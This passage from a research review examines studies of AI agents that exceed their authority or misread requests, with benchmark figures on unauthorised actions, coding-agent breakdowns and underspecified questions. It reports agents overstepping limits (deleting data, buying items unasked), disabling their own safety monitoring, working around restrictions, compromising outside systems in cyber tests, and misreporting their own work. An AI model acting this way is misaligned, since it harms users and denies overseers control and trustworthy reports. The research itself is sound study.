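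They then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks across ten areas, including travel, healthcare and software development. The 14 pressures included an unclear scope, a phrase with two plausible readings, a tempting item next to the real work, and a proper procedure that takes longer than a shortcut. In 118 tasks, the pressure was malicious, such as a planted document with instructions to do something the user hadn't authorised.

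In the test environment, the agent could take either the authorised or the unauthorised route. A simulated user answered only when the agent made contact, and rejected any unauthorised proposal. The researchers ran four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 combinations. A language model judged each run, and a human reviewer agreed with its verdict on authorisation in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

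Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents overstepped about as often when they finished the job (19.1%) as when they didn't (19.7%). When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times each, a given combination of model and harness overstepped at least once on 24.3% of them.

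In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. This may be because developers have trained models to distrust suspicious instructions, while an untidy folder next to the one that needs work doesn't look suspicious.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and type of task. That doesn't prove that asking prevented overreach, since an agent acting more cautiously in a given run might both ask more questions and take fewer unauthorised actions. The simulated user also never approved anything out of bounds, unlike many of Yan's participants. In 68% of the runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, the first question came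 after the first unauthorised action.

SmarterArticles repeated the 19.2% figure in November 2026 and credited it to this study. The figure is accurate, but Zhang and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority on one. They built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped and added pressure to every task, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. The benchmark could also miss some overreach, because it only checks for actions the researchers listed in advance and no run lasted much more than five minutes.

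The article also describes the result as the agent having "decided it knew what needed doing better than you did". The researchers recorded what agents did and didn't measure whether they had decided this. Their list of pressures includes ambiguous phrases and unclear scope, but they didn't report separate rates for those tasks, so the results don't show how many of the 1,315 runs that overstepped began with a misreading.

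### Competence or alignment?

Whether a misreading counts as a failure of alignment depends on what alignment means. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. From that definition, one can argue that misreading is a failure of competence:

1. An agent is aligned with a user if it is trying to do what the user wants.
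2. An agent can try to do what the user wants while being wrong about what that is.
3. An agent that misreads a request is trying to do what the user wants, but has a false belief about what that is.
4. So an agent can misread a request and still be aligned.
5. What it lacks is knowledge or skill, such as familiarity with the user's work or a better grasp of how people talk.
6. So misreading is a failure of competence, not alignment.

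People distinguish misreading a request from disobeying it when they judge each other. An assistant who books the wrong hotel because two have the same name is not disloyal, and learning more about the employer's habits would help. The two failures are also separate research problems, because more knowledge helps an agent that is trying to serve the user but could make an agent with other aims more dangerous.

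The manager has lost 12,000 customers either way, which is a good reason to take misreadings seriously. But this doesn't refute the argument, because a failure of competence can still do serious damage, as when a surgeon kills a patient through lack of skill. The loss is a better objection to the conclusion that misreadings can wait while researchers deal with alignment.

A more serious objection targets the third premise. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager wants to delete the customer records and a 40% chance that the manager wants to archive them. If it archives them by mistake, the manager can still delete them later, but if it deletes them by mistake, the data may be gone. An agent that was trying to do what the manager wanted would archive the records or ask. An agent that deletes them may be trying to complete a plausible version of the request rather than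 to do what the manager wants.

This agent may also have made an honest mistake. It may have thought that the manager would hate an interruption or that the backup made deletion safe, and judging when to ask takes skill. But an agent that cares about the user's wishes should at least become more careful when more is at stake. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues varied whether the unauthorised action would cause direct harm, such as a loss of money or private data. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often when the action would cause direct harm. These tests measured overreach, not misreading, and some agents may not have recognised the harm. Even so, the small difference is some evidence against the view that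 agents are careful but sometimes mistaken.

The conclusion can also mislead if readers take "competence" to mean a single quantity that rises with each new model. Dai and colleagues' shopping results showed that skill at working out what the task is varies separately from skill at doing it. Staying within authority seems to be separate as well. Across Zhang and colleagues' 24 combinations, the share of tasks that agents completed did not correlate with how often they overstepped. More reasoning effort left the overall rate of overstepping almost unchanged, at 19.1% compared with 19.3%. It lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2% to 19.6%. Even if misreading is purely a failure of competence, developers can't assume that more capable models will misread less.

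The argument is sound for an agent that weighed the likely readings and the cost of error and still got the task wrong, but much weaker for one that noticed the ambiguity and ignored it.

### Why motive is hard to establish

Two disclosures from October 2026 show that an agent's actions can reveal little about its reasons. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

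Both kinds of behaviour have several possible explanations. An agent that treats a routine instruction as permission for something else may have misread the instruction's scope, focused so much on finishing that it never considered the scope, or understood the limit and ignored it. An agent that works around a restriction may have mistaken it for a technical fault, or may have known it was deliberate.

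Sometimes even misreading and misdiagnosis are hard to separate. Kanchi quotes Anthropic's explanation of earlier incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic said the models had acted "under the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". They were wrong about the situation, since the systems were real and belonged to other people, and also about what the evaluators had asked for.

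One way to test whether a mistaken belief caused an agent's misbehavior is to correct the belief and run the agent again. If it then behaves properly, the belief probably mattered. Anthropic did something similar in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents. It edited a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 less reason to think it was in a simulation. The model kept attacking, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. That is evidence against mistaken belief as the whole explanation, but the exercise called for an attack, and the edits may still have left the model some doubt.

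Asking the agent is less reliable. According to SmarterArticles, OpenClaw appears to have lost Yue's instruction to wait for approval when it condensed her large inbox to fit its working memory. Yet when she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", which sounds like an admission that it knowingly disobeyed. If the instruction had been lost, her question would have reminded the agent of the rule, and it could then agree that it had broken the rule without having had access to it at the time.

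Forgetting an instruction can also be classed as a failure of either alignment or competence, depending on the definition used. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". OpenAI lists this change under improved alignment, but by Christiano's definition, better memory for instructions is a gain in competence.

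## How often agent failures start with a wrong reading

Estimates of the share of agent failures that start with a misread request range from under a tenth to more than half. Some of the spread reflects real differences between tasks, since customers leave more unsaid when talking to a service agent than benchmark designers do when writing a question. The rest comes from differences in how researchers identified and classified failures.

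### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 logged coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. About 14,800 of the sessions came from chat histories that developers had published on GitHub, and the rest from SWE-chat. The study did not count cases where a developer threw away the agent's work and redid it without comment, because the log contained no objection.

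GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 breakdowns. In a second pass it discarded those that the quoted messages did not support, which left 16,118. Two human experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% of them genuine. The model then labelled each breakdown by symptom:

| Symptom | All sessions | Code editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
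| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because 30% of the breakdowns had more than one label. Developers tend to work closely with agents in code editors such as Cursor, and to give broader jobs to command-line agents such as Claude Code.

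Misread intent accounts for about 4,300 breakdowns, or roughly one for every five sessions. In most of these, the agent made a plausible guess at what a vague request meant. One developer asked "could we paginate?", and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page.

Another developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides' format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The model labelled this both a misreading and overreach. Of the overreach breakdowns, 39% also had the misreading label.

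The model labeled an underspecified instruction as a cause of 44% of the misreadings, which is about 1,900 cases, or 12% of all breakdowns. The 44% is surprisingly low because the model's instructions defined misread intent as cases where "the request left interpretive room and the agent filled it incorrectly". Every misreading should involve some gap in the request by that definition.

The labels for causes were less reliable than those for symptoms, which may explain part of the mismatch. Two experts labelled 100 breakdowns and resolved their disagreements. The model matched their final labels 84% of the time on symptoms but only 72% on causes. The experts had initially agreed on the cause in just 65% of cases. The model also had instructions to prefer a single cause, so if an agent guessed at a loose request without first looking at the code, the model might have attributed the breakdown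 only to haste. For 27% of all breakdowns, it could not determine any cause from the log.

### What the breakdowns cost

Across all seven symptoms, 90.5% of breakdowns only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 cases (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a release without confirmation, so they look more like broken constraints than misreadings. These figures are approximate, since the model's ratings of damage severity matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

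The logs showed a fix for only 9% of breakdowns. The agent made 91% of those fixes after the developer pointed out the problem, and 3% on its own. The low rate of self-correction is partly due to the method, because a collection of developers' objections would seldom include cases where the agent caught and fixed its own misreading before the developer objected.

Breakdowns also tended to recur within a project. After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Perhaps some projects are harder for agents, or perhaps developers who keep leaving out the same background keep getting the same kind of mistake.

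### Why the falling share is misleading

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per developer message fell, and so did the share of breakdowns that were misreadings. But that share rose slightly both in editors and on the command line, though neither rise was statistically significant, so the overall fall doesn't show that agents got better at interpreting requests.

Misreadings probably fell as a share of all breakdowns because command-line sessions, where they make up a smaller share, became more common over the period. Suppose misreadings had stayed at 28.4% of breakdowns in editors and 24.3% on the command line. If the command line's share of all breakdowns had grown from 10% to 60%, the combined share of misreadings would have dropped from 28.0% to 25.9%, even if agents had not changed how they interpreted requests.

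The same shift towards the command line could explain some of the overall fall in breakdowns. Tang and colleagues found 0.13 breakdowns per developer message in editors and 0.05 on the command line, so the shift would lower the average even if no agent improved.

### The error that sank the run

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for the error responsible for each of 170 failed runs, rather than relying on what developers had noticed and complained about. They read each run by hand, marked every error, and gave the earliest one from which the agent did not recover one of nine labels. Three people separately labelled 30 runs, and their average agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

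The runs came from four sources:

- τ-bench, where a single agent serves a simulated retail customer (39 failures in 115 tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent)
- Flash, a system that follows troubleshooting guides to diagnose recurring faults in cloud services (42)
- Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks (44)
- a mixture from two earlier collections of failed runs, one of which was MAST (45)

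Barke and colleagues give the results as percentages for each source. Converted back into runs, they are:

| Error | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted a tool's output | 8 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 52 |
| Did not follow instructions or the plan | 8 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 41 |
| Underspecified user intent | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Invented information | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
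| Intent–plan misalignment | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Hit a guardrail or access restriction | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| System failure | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| No tool for the request | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Invalid tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All failed runs | 39 | 42 | 44 | 45 | 170 |

(The published percentages for the mixture account for only 44 of its 45 runs.)

Two of the labels concern the user's request. Intent–plan misalignment accounts for 13 runs and underspecified user intent for 21. Together they account for 34 of the 170 runs, or 20%.

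The share varies widely by source. The two labels cover 19 of the 39 failures on τ-bench (49%), 8 of 42 in Flash (19%), 4 of 44 in Magentic-One (9%) and 3 of 45 in the mixture (7%). Without τ-bench, the pooled share would be 15 of 131, or 11%. The 20% average therefore depends on how many runs the researchers took from each source.

The paper describes intent–plan misalignment in two incompatible ways, so the 13 runs with that label may not be misreadings. In the list of labels, the agent "misinterprets the user's goal or constraints", which would make all 13 misreadings. A later passage on telling the labels apart describes an agent that forms "the wrong plan from the correct intent", which would make none of them misreadings. The annotators probably used the first description, since it matches their checklist for settling ambiguous cases.

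The other label is broader than misreading. It covers agents that guess a missing detail incorrectly and agents that can't finish because they never obtained the detail. An agent that gets stuck because it lacks an order number, for example, hasn't misread anything. Depending on the definitions, the number of true misreadings could be from 0 to 34, though both extremes are unlikely.

### Pinning a failure to a step

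A failed run often contains several errors, so it matters which one Barke and colleagues chose as decisive. They marked 295 errors in the 44 Magentic-One runs alone. In one run, annotators for an earlier dataset, Who&When, had chosen step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't get at some documents. But the coordinating agent got round this by switching to an agent that reads files. Working from the same log, Barke and colleagues chose step 33, where the file-reading agent tried to open a file that did not exist.

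Misreadings are particularly hard to place. Take the agent that thought the operations manager wanted old customers deleted, and suppose that its run went like this:

1. At step 1, it queries the database for customers to delete.
2. At step 4, it backs up the table.
3. At step 9, it deletes 12,000 customers.
4. At step 15, it deletes the backup to free up disk space.

The paper defines the decisive error both as the first "unrecoverable" failure and as the earliest one from which the agent "does not recover". In this case, the two definitions pick different steps. The agent never recovers from its misreading, which is already visible in the query at step 1. But it could have restored the customers until it deleted the backup at step 15, so that deletion is the first unrecoverable error. An annotator who chose step 15 might record the failure as carelessness with backups, and the misreading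 would not be counted.

Some misreadings can't be tied to a single step. An agent can settle on a reading before it produces anything that shows up in the log. And if its mistake was failing to ask the manager what "clean up" meant, that mistake lasted from step 1 to step 9.

Language models are worse than people at this kind of labelling. Barke and colleagues had GPT-5 diagnose the same runs, with and without a log of the rules each run appeared to break. The best versions found the exact step in 43% of τ-bench runs, 36% of Magentic-One runs, 62% of the mixture and 83% of Flash runs, though half of the Flash runs had three steps or fewer.

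GPT-5 rarely identified problems with intent when it judged τ-bench runs. It judged each run three times, including six runs with intent–plan misalignment and 13 with underspecified intent. With a checklist but no log of broken rules, it identified the misalignment in 1 of 18 judgements. With the log, it did so in 11 of 18. It did not identify underspecified intent in any of the 39 judgements, with or without the log.

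This is a reason to be cautious about any large study that relies on a model to identify why agents failed. Tang and colleagues' model had an easier job because the logs contained a developer's complaint. When nobody complains in a log, a model may have little evidence that the agent did the wrong task.

### What happens when the request is clearer

Changing the request and running the same task again is a better test of why an agent failed than reading its log, which can only suggest a cause. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ElderBench* with requests from older smartphone users. They interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 about what they would like a phone agent to do, and collected 249 usable requests. Many were indirect or incomplete, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it."

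The researchers first examined why one agent, AutoGLM, failed 63 of the 130 tasks it attempted on a live device. They attributed 36 failures (57%) to what they call the "intent/capability boundary". That category includes taking the remark about the sound as a question, and not working out what "this" meant in "turn this off". But it also includes attempts to do things the phone's permissions didn't allow, so misreadings probably caused less than 57% of the failures. Another 21 failures came from poor planning or losing track of progress, and only two from tapping the wrong place or similar slips.

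They then rewrote 100 of the requests as short, explicit instructions for the same tasks. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, and those of a second model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, rose from 23 to 46. Rewriting removed a net 24 of AutoGLM's 63 failures and 23 of Qwen's 77, so unclear wording may have caused 30% to 38% of the failures.

But the researchers had also sorted the original requests by type, and the ones that were already clear improved about as much as the others:

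| Original request | Tasks | AutoGLM's successes | Qwen3-VL-Flash's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5, then 9 | 3, then 7 |
| Indirect, ambiguous, halting or underspecified | 82 | 32, then 52 | 20, then 39 |

Both models gained 22 percentage points on the clear requests, compared with 24 (AutoGLM) and 23 (Qwen) on the rest. If rewriting helped mainly by removing ambiguity, the models should have gained much less on the clear requests. Only 18 requests were clear, so the similarity could be due to chance. It could also mean that the models handle terse commands better for some other reason, perhaps because those commands resemble the instructions in their training data.

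The experiment shows that wording affects success, but not how much of the effect comes from misreading. The agents also got a single request and no further conversation, so they had to guess at anything missing. Misreadings may be less common when the user can answer questions.

### Taxonomies that leave misreading out

Two large collections of agent failures have no category for misreading. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of failures in the posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The category closest to misreading is "planning failure", in which the agent plans work the user never asked for. It makes up 1.8% of the descriptions.

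The 1.8% figure doesn't measure how many failures misreading causes. Mittal and colleagues defined a failure as a departure from how the user expected the agent to carry out the task, so a misreading can end up under several of their headings, including ignoring an instruction (13.0%), departing from an agreed plan (11.5%) and acting outside the task (7.5%). If an agent deleted the operations manager's records of old customers, the manager would probably post that it had destroyed data without asking, because people who know exactly what they meant may not notice that their request allowed another reading.

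The researchers also tested whether complaints on Reddit reflect what users experience. They asked 73 people, most of them frequent users of agents, to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. The researchers then gave each participant written scenarios for five categories and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. Every category had happened to at least one participant. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about an agent flattering or apologizing too much had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

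The share of people who had experienced a type of failure had almost no correlation with how often participants mentioned it unprompted (rank correlation of −0.06) or how often it appeared on Reddit (0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the shares are rough. Still, the results suggest that counting complaints is a poor way to estimate how common a failure is.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases of harm and controversy involving AI. They defined 12 types of failure, mostly by what the people involved could see, stop or undo. Misreading is not one of the types, but they say, without giving a number, that in many of the incidents "the agent simply misread an ordinary request".

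Wang and colleagues illustrate limited visibility with a case that resembles the customer-records job. Someone asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing. Limited visibility is a reasonable description of what went wrong for the user, but a count based on it wouldn't show that the trouble began with the meaning of "clean up".

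The most common type of failure in the collection is "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what users understood they had delegated. It applies to 261 incidents (38%). In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Operator may have taken "find" to mean "buy", or it may have understood the request and gone further. In another, Snapchat's chatbot told a user it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. That incident did not involve a misread request, so the 38% does not measure how many incidents began with a misreading.

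### Why the shares differ so much

| Study | Failures counted | How the failure came to light | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 breakdowns in coding sessions | The developer objected | Misread intent | 27% |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs | A benchmark or annotator found an error | Intent–plan misalignment and underspecified intent | 20% |
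| Zhan and colleagues | 63 failed phone tasks | A language model judged the result | Intent or capability boundary | 57% |
| Mittal and colleagues | 6,623 descriptions on Reddit | A user posted about it | Planning failure | 1.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 public incidents | Someone reported it publicly | Boundary violation | 38% |

Each percentage is a share of failures, so it also depends on how often agents fail in other ways. Suppose an agent fails 100 jobs out of 1,000, 25 of them through misreading. If a new model misreads just as often but cuts the other 75 failures to 25, misreading's share doubles to 50% even though total failures halve.

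The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Baumann and colleagues, as cited by Tang and colleagues, found that SWE-chat users pushed back in 41% of turns and interrupted the agent in 5%. Yet Tang and colleagues found only about five breakdowns per 100 developer messages on the command line, partly because they asked the model to record only problems that had "materially impeded" the developer. Their data can't show whether small misreadings that take one message to correct are more or less common than the 27% suggests.

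Tang and colleagues' count also leaves out misreadings that no developer objected to. In their second pass, they discarded about 2,700 proposed breakdowns that the model had labeled as misunderstandings of the developer, because the developer had never objected. Many of those developers were presumably satisfied, but others may have fixed the work themselves or not yet noticed that it was wrong. If all 2,700 were real misreadings and the other discarded cases were not real breakdowns, misreading's share of breakdowns would rise from 27% to 37%. Such errors are easier to catch in a benchmark, because someone has written down the intended task and can compare the result with it.

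Benchmarks have the opposite weakness, since many give the agent a complete request. Barke and colleagues found no failures from underspecified intent in Magentic-One or the mixture, where most tasks state what counts as a correct answer. They found 13 on τ-bench, where the agent may have to ask the customer for details. An agent that never asks could do badly on τ-bench and still do well on tasks with complete requests.

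Finally, the studies divide blame differently. When the manager writes "clean up the old customer records" and the agent deletes them, a researcher can say that the request was unclear, that the agent misunderstood it, or that the agent should have asked. All three can be true. Tang and colleagues could record the misreading as a symptom and the unclear request as its cause. Barke and colleagues allowed only one label per run, so some of their 21 underspecified requests and 13 misalignments may be the same kind of failure under different labels. The choice matters in practice because a company that blames unclear requests will train its staff to write better ones, while one that blames the agent may look for a product that asks more questions.

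### What can be concluded

Coding agents misread the developer's intent in about a quarter of the breakdowns that developers objected to, both in editors and on the command line. Command-line agents broke stated constraints about twice as often as they misread intent. In editors the gap was only four percentage points, which is too small to rank the two problems firmly because the model that labelled the symptoms got about one in six wrong. The developers had all chosen to make their sessions public, and people who do that may write different requests from other developers.

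The share of failures that start with a wrong reading seems to depend on how much the user leaves unsaid, so an overall average is less useful. On the most favourable definitions, problems with the user's request account for about half of the failures in customer service and under a tenth on tasks that are mostly complete as written. The customer-service figure comes from 39 runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so it may not hold for current agents.

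None of these studies measures how likely an agent is to misread a particular request. Researchers could measure this more directly by having agents write down their reading of a request before starting work, and asking users whether it is right before showing them any results. This would catch misreadings that users would have missed in the finished work, and researchers wouldn't have to infer the cause of a failure from a log. Dai and colleagues did something similar when they had agents rank candidate tasks, but they used requests that a language model had deliberately made vague. The same test on requests from people's own work would give a much better estimate.

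## Assumptions, unspoken and stated

Agents often fill gaps in a vague request as they work, using the context, whatever their tools make easy, or habits learned in training, which can favour making a plausible guess over asking a question. If an agent wrote down its reading of the request before starting work, it would have to reveal these assumptions.

Agents can choose the same cutoff for "old" in the operations manager's request for different reasons. One agent finds a project file that defines old customers as those with no order in 36 months. Another finds no such file and picks three years without an order because similar rules were common in the code and documents it learned from. A third picks the same rule because the customer table has a column for the last order, while login dates are in a separate system. All three select the same 12,000 customers, but only the first uses the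 company's definition.

What the agent tells the manager also matters:

| Type | What the agent does | What it tells the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Safe inference | Uses the 36-month cutoff in the project file | Nothing, or a passing mention |
| Silent assumption | Picks three years without an order | "I archived 12,000 old customers." |
| Stated assumption | Picks three years without an order | "I counted customers with no order in three years as old. Is that right?" |

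A safe inference has good support in the context, so a question about it would probably annoy the manager. It can still be wrong, for instance if someone wrote the project file for a marketing campaign. A stated assumption is most useful before the agent acts. If the agent deletes the customer records and their backup and then explains the cutoff it used, the manager learns what went wrong too late to fix it.

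### How 150 agents filled the same gap

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents the same six questions and the same ten years of data on trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. All the agents ran in Claude Code, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, and none could see the others' work.

One question was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents added up the dollar value of the trades and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both answers are right because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so people traded fewer shares for more money. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between the agents' estimates. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.25 percentage points or less.

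Gao and Xiao had no particular measure in mind, so neither group of agents misread the question. But 60% of the agents would have given an answer with the wrong sign to a user who meant shares, and 40% would have done so to a user who meant dollars. Each agent wrote a report of 2,000 to 4,000 words in which it presumably named its measure, but a reader who didn't know that the choice mattered could easily overlook it.

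The agents agreed much more when a question defined its terms. One question defined the quoted spread as the difference between the lowest price a seller will accept and the highest price a buyer will pay. All 150 agents found that it had fallen, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 0.43 points. Another question described the realized spread, a measure of the profit made by those who stand ready to trade, but didn't say how to weight each trade. The middle half of the estimates for that question spanned 5.28 points.

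The two models also had different defaults:

| Choice | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured volume in dollars | 50% | 80% |
| Measured market efficiency with a variance ratio | 13% | 100% |
| Gave every trade equal weight in the realized spread | 79% | 18% |
| Used daily data | 93% | 72% |

Since the instructions and data were identical, these differences probably come from training. In *Stop Asking AI for Answers*, Kowal suggests finding hidden assumptions by running an analysis five times and looking for places where the answers split. Given the shares in the table, five Sonnet runs would disagree about the measure of volume 94% of the time, and five Opus runs 67% of the time. But every Opus agent measured market efficiency the same way, so repeating that analysis with Opus would probably never show that there was a choice.

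Context can also push agents towards a choice. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that giving agents different personas was enough to make them report different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data and question.

The agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment also readily changed their choices. Many revised their methods in response to written criticism from other AI agents, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. The researchers then showed every agent the same five highly rated reports. Two of these measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one by the number of trades, so they gave no clear reason to switch. Yet 136 of the 150 agents changed their measure, which Gao and Xiao call "imitation without understanding". Of the 90 that had used dollars, 78 moved to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares moved to dollars.

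### Research questions with a detail missing

A deep research agent searches the web and academic papers over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNDERSPEC-DR, a test of what such agents do when a question lacks a detail.

To find out what people leave out, they had three junior researchers put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks. When a report missed the mark, the researcher rewrote the question and tried again. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final version contained information that the first had lacked:

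- **Scope**, such as a period, place, population or field, was missing from 45% of the first questions.
- **Terminology**, meaning the precise name of a concept or thing, was missing from 37%.
- **Preferences**, such as criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer, were missing from 33%.

About a fifth lacked more than one of these. Three people are too few to show how often researchers in general leave out each kind of detail. The percentages also depend on DR Tulu, because nobody needed to rewrite a question if the agent guessed the missing detail correctly.

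Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove or blur the same kinds of detail in questions from three benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. To test whether the rewrites were realistic, they applied the same procedure to the junior researchers' final questions. Another model, asked to tell those rewrites from the questions the junior researchers had first typed, was right only 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another.

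Three agents answered the complete and altered questions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. A language model graded each report on how well it answered the complete question. These are the average scores, out of 1, on the benchmark ResearchQA:

| Question | DR Tulu | Tongyi | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Without preferences | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
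| Without scope | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Without precise terms | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Without any of these | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The rows cover different sets of questions because not every question contained every kind of detail. Only 27 questions had preferences to remove. On the other two benchmarks, removing all the details lowered the agents' scores by 26% to 53%.

One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. When the rewrite left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another rewrite dropped "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating atopic dermatitis, a skin condition, with methotrexate. DR Tulu safely inferred the severity, covered moderate and severe cases, and kept its perfect score.

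Some of the lost marks are weak evidence of poor judgement by the agents. When a rewrite replaced the name of one species with "a fungus", no agent could have known which fungus the user meant. An agent could only have asked, or told the user what it was assuming.

Wen and colleagues also report that incomplete questions didn't lead to more hallucination. They base this on citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them. When all three kinds of detail were removed, citation precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. The measure doesn't cover claims without citations, and the researchers couldn't calculate it for Tongyi, whose reports had none. Even so, the result fits the idea that agents misread the question, since a report can answer the wrong question with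 citations as sound as usual, and a user who checked them would find nothing unusual.

The agents' searches suggest where the substitute details came from. Wen and colleagues tried to trace each word in a search to the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already found. When questions lacked details, fewer of the search terms came from the user's question, and usually more had no traceable source. The researchers attribute those untraced words to what the model learned in training. Part of the shift probably occurs simply because a vaguer question contains fewer useful search terms. With vaguer questions, the agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents, but didn't use more of what they found to guide later searches.

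### What the agents told the user

Wen and colleagues sorted the runs by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or gave no sign of noticing a gap. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192. When the question lacked all three kinds of detail, the results were:

| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
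|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

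The agents asked even less often when fewer details were missing. Across all types of altered question, they showed no sign of noticing in 46.7% to 97.4% of runs.

For three of the four types of altered question, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is hard to fill, which would make those reports worse whatever the agent said. Their results therefore can't show whether stating an assumption helps or harms the report.

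Each report was also graded before any user could respond to it. In the fungus example, DR Tulu stated that it would interpret the question as covering two kinds of organism, and its score still fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who read that sentence could have named the right species and asked again. The score doesn't reflect this chance to correct the agent, which is the main reason to state an assumption. But the user would have had to wait for the entire report to see a mistaken assumption that the agent could have checked with them in one line at the start.

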